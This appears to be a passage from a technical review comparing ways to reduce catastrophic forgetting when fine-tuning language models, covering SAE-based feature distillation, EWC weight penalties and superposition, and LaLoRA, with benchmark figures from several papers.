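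The weight $\lambda$ changes during training so that the penalty stays near 15% of the total loss. If the task loss is 1 and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{FD}}$ is 0.05, the target is $\lambda = (0.15/0.85) \times (1/0.05) \approx 3.5$. $\lambda$ moves gradually towards the target and stays between 0.2 and 10. On TRACE with Llama-2-7B-Chat, earlier tasks lost 0.46 percentage points on average with this adjustment, compared with 2.38 with a fixed weight of 1.

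The clearest evidence for SAE-FD comes from three runs with Vicuna-7B on TRACE. Final accuracy was 40.2% with ordinary LoRA, 49.7% with example replay and 53.4% with SAE-FD. All three methods had learned the individual tasks about equally well. Most of the paper's other comparisons use scores from earlier papers with different training schedules, so they are weaker evidence about the method.

The evidence that the SAE itself helps is mixed. In Vicuna, SAE-FD scored 53.5%, compared with 51.3% for matching the raw activations. In Mistral-7B, the scores were 57.1% and 56.8%, a smaller gap than the one between two SAE-FD results the paper reports for that model (57.1% and 57.8%). However, SAE-FD did reduce average forgetting in Mistral-7B from 3.3 points to 1.5.

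After all eight tasks, the SAE still reconstructed 90.3% of the variance in Vicuna's activations, compared with 94.7% at the start. As with BLOCK-EM, good reconstruction doesn't prove that the features kept their meanings.

Zhang and colleagues report that SAE-FD makes training take 1.85 times as long overall, while Ning and colleagues found that each step takes 3.8 times as long. The two groups used different models, adapters and batch sizes, so the claim that the replay variant takes a third as long per step as SAE-FD may not hold in other setups. SAE-FD might also have scored higher in the comparison with better tuning. Ning and colleagues kept its original target of 15%, but in the original experiments a target of 35% increased accuracy from 52.7% to 54.4% and removed the forgetting.

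### Why a weight penalty may protect too much

After each task, EWC estimates how important each weight is. It uses the Fisher information $F_i$, which is the average squared gradient of the log-probability of the task's answers with respect to weight $i$. It then adds this penalty during later tasks:

$$\lambda \sum_i F_i(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

Here $\theta_i^*$ is the value of weight $i$ at the end of the earlier task. This penalty has the same form as the ceiling penalty, but it applies to weights instead of features and has a ceiling of zero and no floor.

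In the Gemma experiments, no strength of this penalty gave both good retention and good learning. At $\lambda = 10^4$, retention reached 0.991, but plasticity fell to 0.412. At the chosen value of $10^2$, retention was 0.896 and plasticity was 0.584.

Ning and colleagues attribute this partly to superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. One weight then serves many unrelated concepts. If a weight helps with both German grammar and arithmetic, protecting it for the German task also makes arithmetic harder to learn. To measure this mixing, they expressed the direction that each MLP neuron writes to as a combination of SAE features. The median neuron required 500 to 1,350 features, depending on the layer.

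They then ran two tests, one of which measured separability. For each of two tasks, they selected the 5% of SAE features most active on the task and the 5% of neurons with the highest Fisher information for it. They used a linear classifier to predict a unit's task from its direction. The AUROC was 0.87 to 0.88 for features and 0.50, no better than chance, for neurons.

The collateral test measures how much of a feature's direction lies in the space spanned by the neurons that matter for another task. Protecting neurons for task A exposed task B's features to the protection 91% as much as task A's own features on TRACE, and 96% as much on MedCL. Protecting features instead of neurons lowered these figures to 43% and 61%.

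Both tests support the argument that weight protection is less selective, but they don't measure forgetting. The collateral comparison may also favour features, because it seems to measure them differently, by how much the two tasks' sets of top features overlap. If the test treated protected features as it treats neurons, the directions of the roughly 820 features in a top 5% would also span a large space and expose many other features. Both tests also examine neurons in the original model, whereas EWC penalises entries of the LoRA matrices.

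### The strongest case for a weight penalty

*Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* makes a better case for penalising weights. Its method, LaLoRA, applies an EWC-style penalty that pulls the LoRA weights towards their starting values. It estimates each weight's importance using one small batch from each of three common-sense datasets, which stand in for the unavailable pretraining data.

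Although it acts on weights, this penalty is closely related to a KL penalty on neutral text. For a small weight change $\Delta\theta$,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\theta_0} \,\Vert\, p_\theta) \approx \frac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^\top F\, \Delta\theta$$

where $F$ is the full Fisher information matrix on that text. LaLoRA keeps only the diagonal of $F$ and estimates it once, before training. It therefore ignores interactions between weights and becomes less accurate as they move, but it never has to process the neutral text again.

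In practice, LaLoRA penalises only the matrix $B$. Because $B$ starts at zero, changing $A$ alone has no effect, so every entry of $A$ gets an importance of exactly zero. In the published run, 60% of the adapter's parameters had zero importance, which is the same number of parameters as $A$ contains. Of the remaining parameters, the most important moved about 110 times less than with ordinary LoRA.

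The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B on school maths problems and measured retention as average accuracy on the same three common-sense datasets. They also tested a penalty that treats all weights as equally important. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Training | Common-sense accuracy | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 60.9% | 24.8% |
| LaLoRA, $\lambda = 10^3$ | 64.9% | 24.0% |
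| LaLoRA, $\lambda = 10^5$ | 65.7% | 24.9% |
| LaLoRA, $\lambda = 10^6$ | 65.9% | 22.3% |
| Equal importance, $\lambda = 5 \times 10^{-4}$ | 63.3% | 24.8% |
| Equal importance, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 65.7% | 18.4% |

The researchers used validation data to choose $\lambda = 10^3$ as the setting that favours retention. It improved common-sense accuracy by 4 points and lowered maths accuracy by 0.8 points, which is less than the variation between runs. At a common-sense accuracy of 65.7%, LaLoRA scored 6.5 points higher on maths than the equal-importance penalty. Knowing which weights matter therefore helped a lot, even if each weight is involved in many concepts.

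LaLoRA did even better with Llama-3.1-8B. At $\lambda = 5{,}000$, common-sense accuracy rose from 61.6% to 70.6% and maths accuracy from 34.9% to 40.9%. The equal-importance penalty reached 70.0% on common sense but only 37.6% on maths.

The main weakness of these results is that the penalty and the retention test use the same three datasets. The researchers partly addressed this by estimating importance from only one dataset at a time. For two of the datasets, this substantially reduced forgetting on all three. But all three test similar abilities, so we don't know whether the penalty would also preserve others, such as translation or programming.

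LaLoRA also adds very little time or memory to training. Estimating the importance scores took less than 3 seconds, and the penalty added 0.006 seconds to a training step of about 0.8 seconds. It used about 40 megabytes of extra memory, because the adapter has only 4.6 million parameters.

LaLoRA's good results are consistent with EWC's weaker ones because LaLoRA had to protect only one earlier state. Over a sequence of tasks, EWC adds up the importance scores from every finished task, so fewer weights can change freely with each new task.
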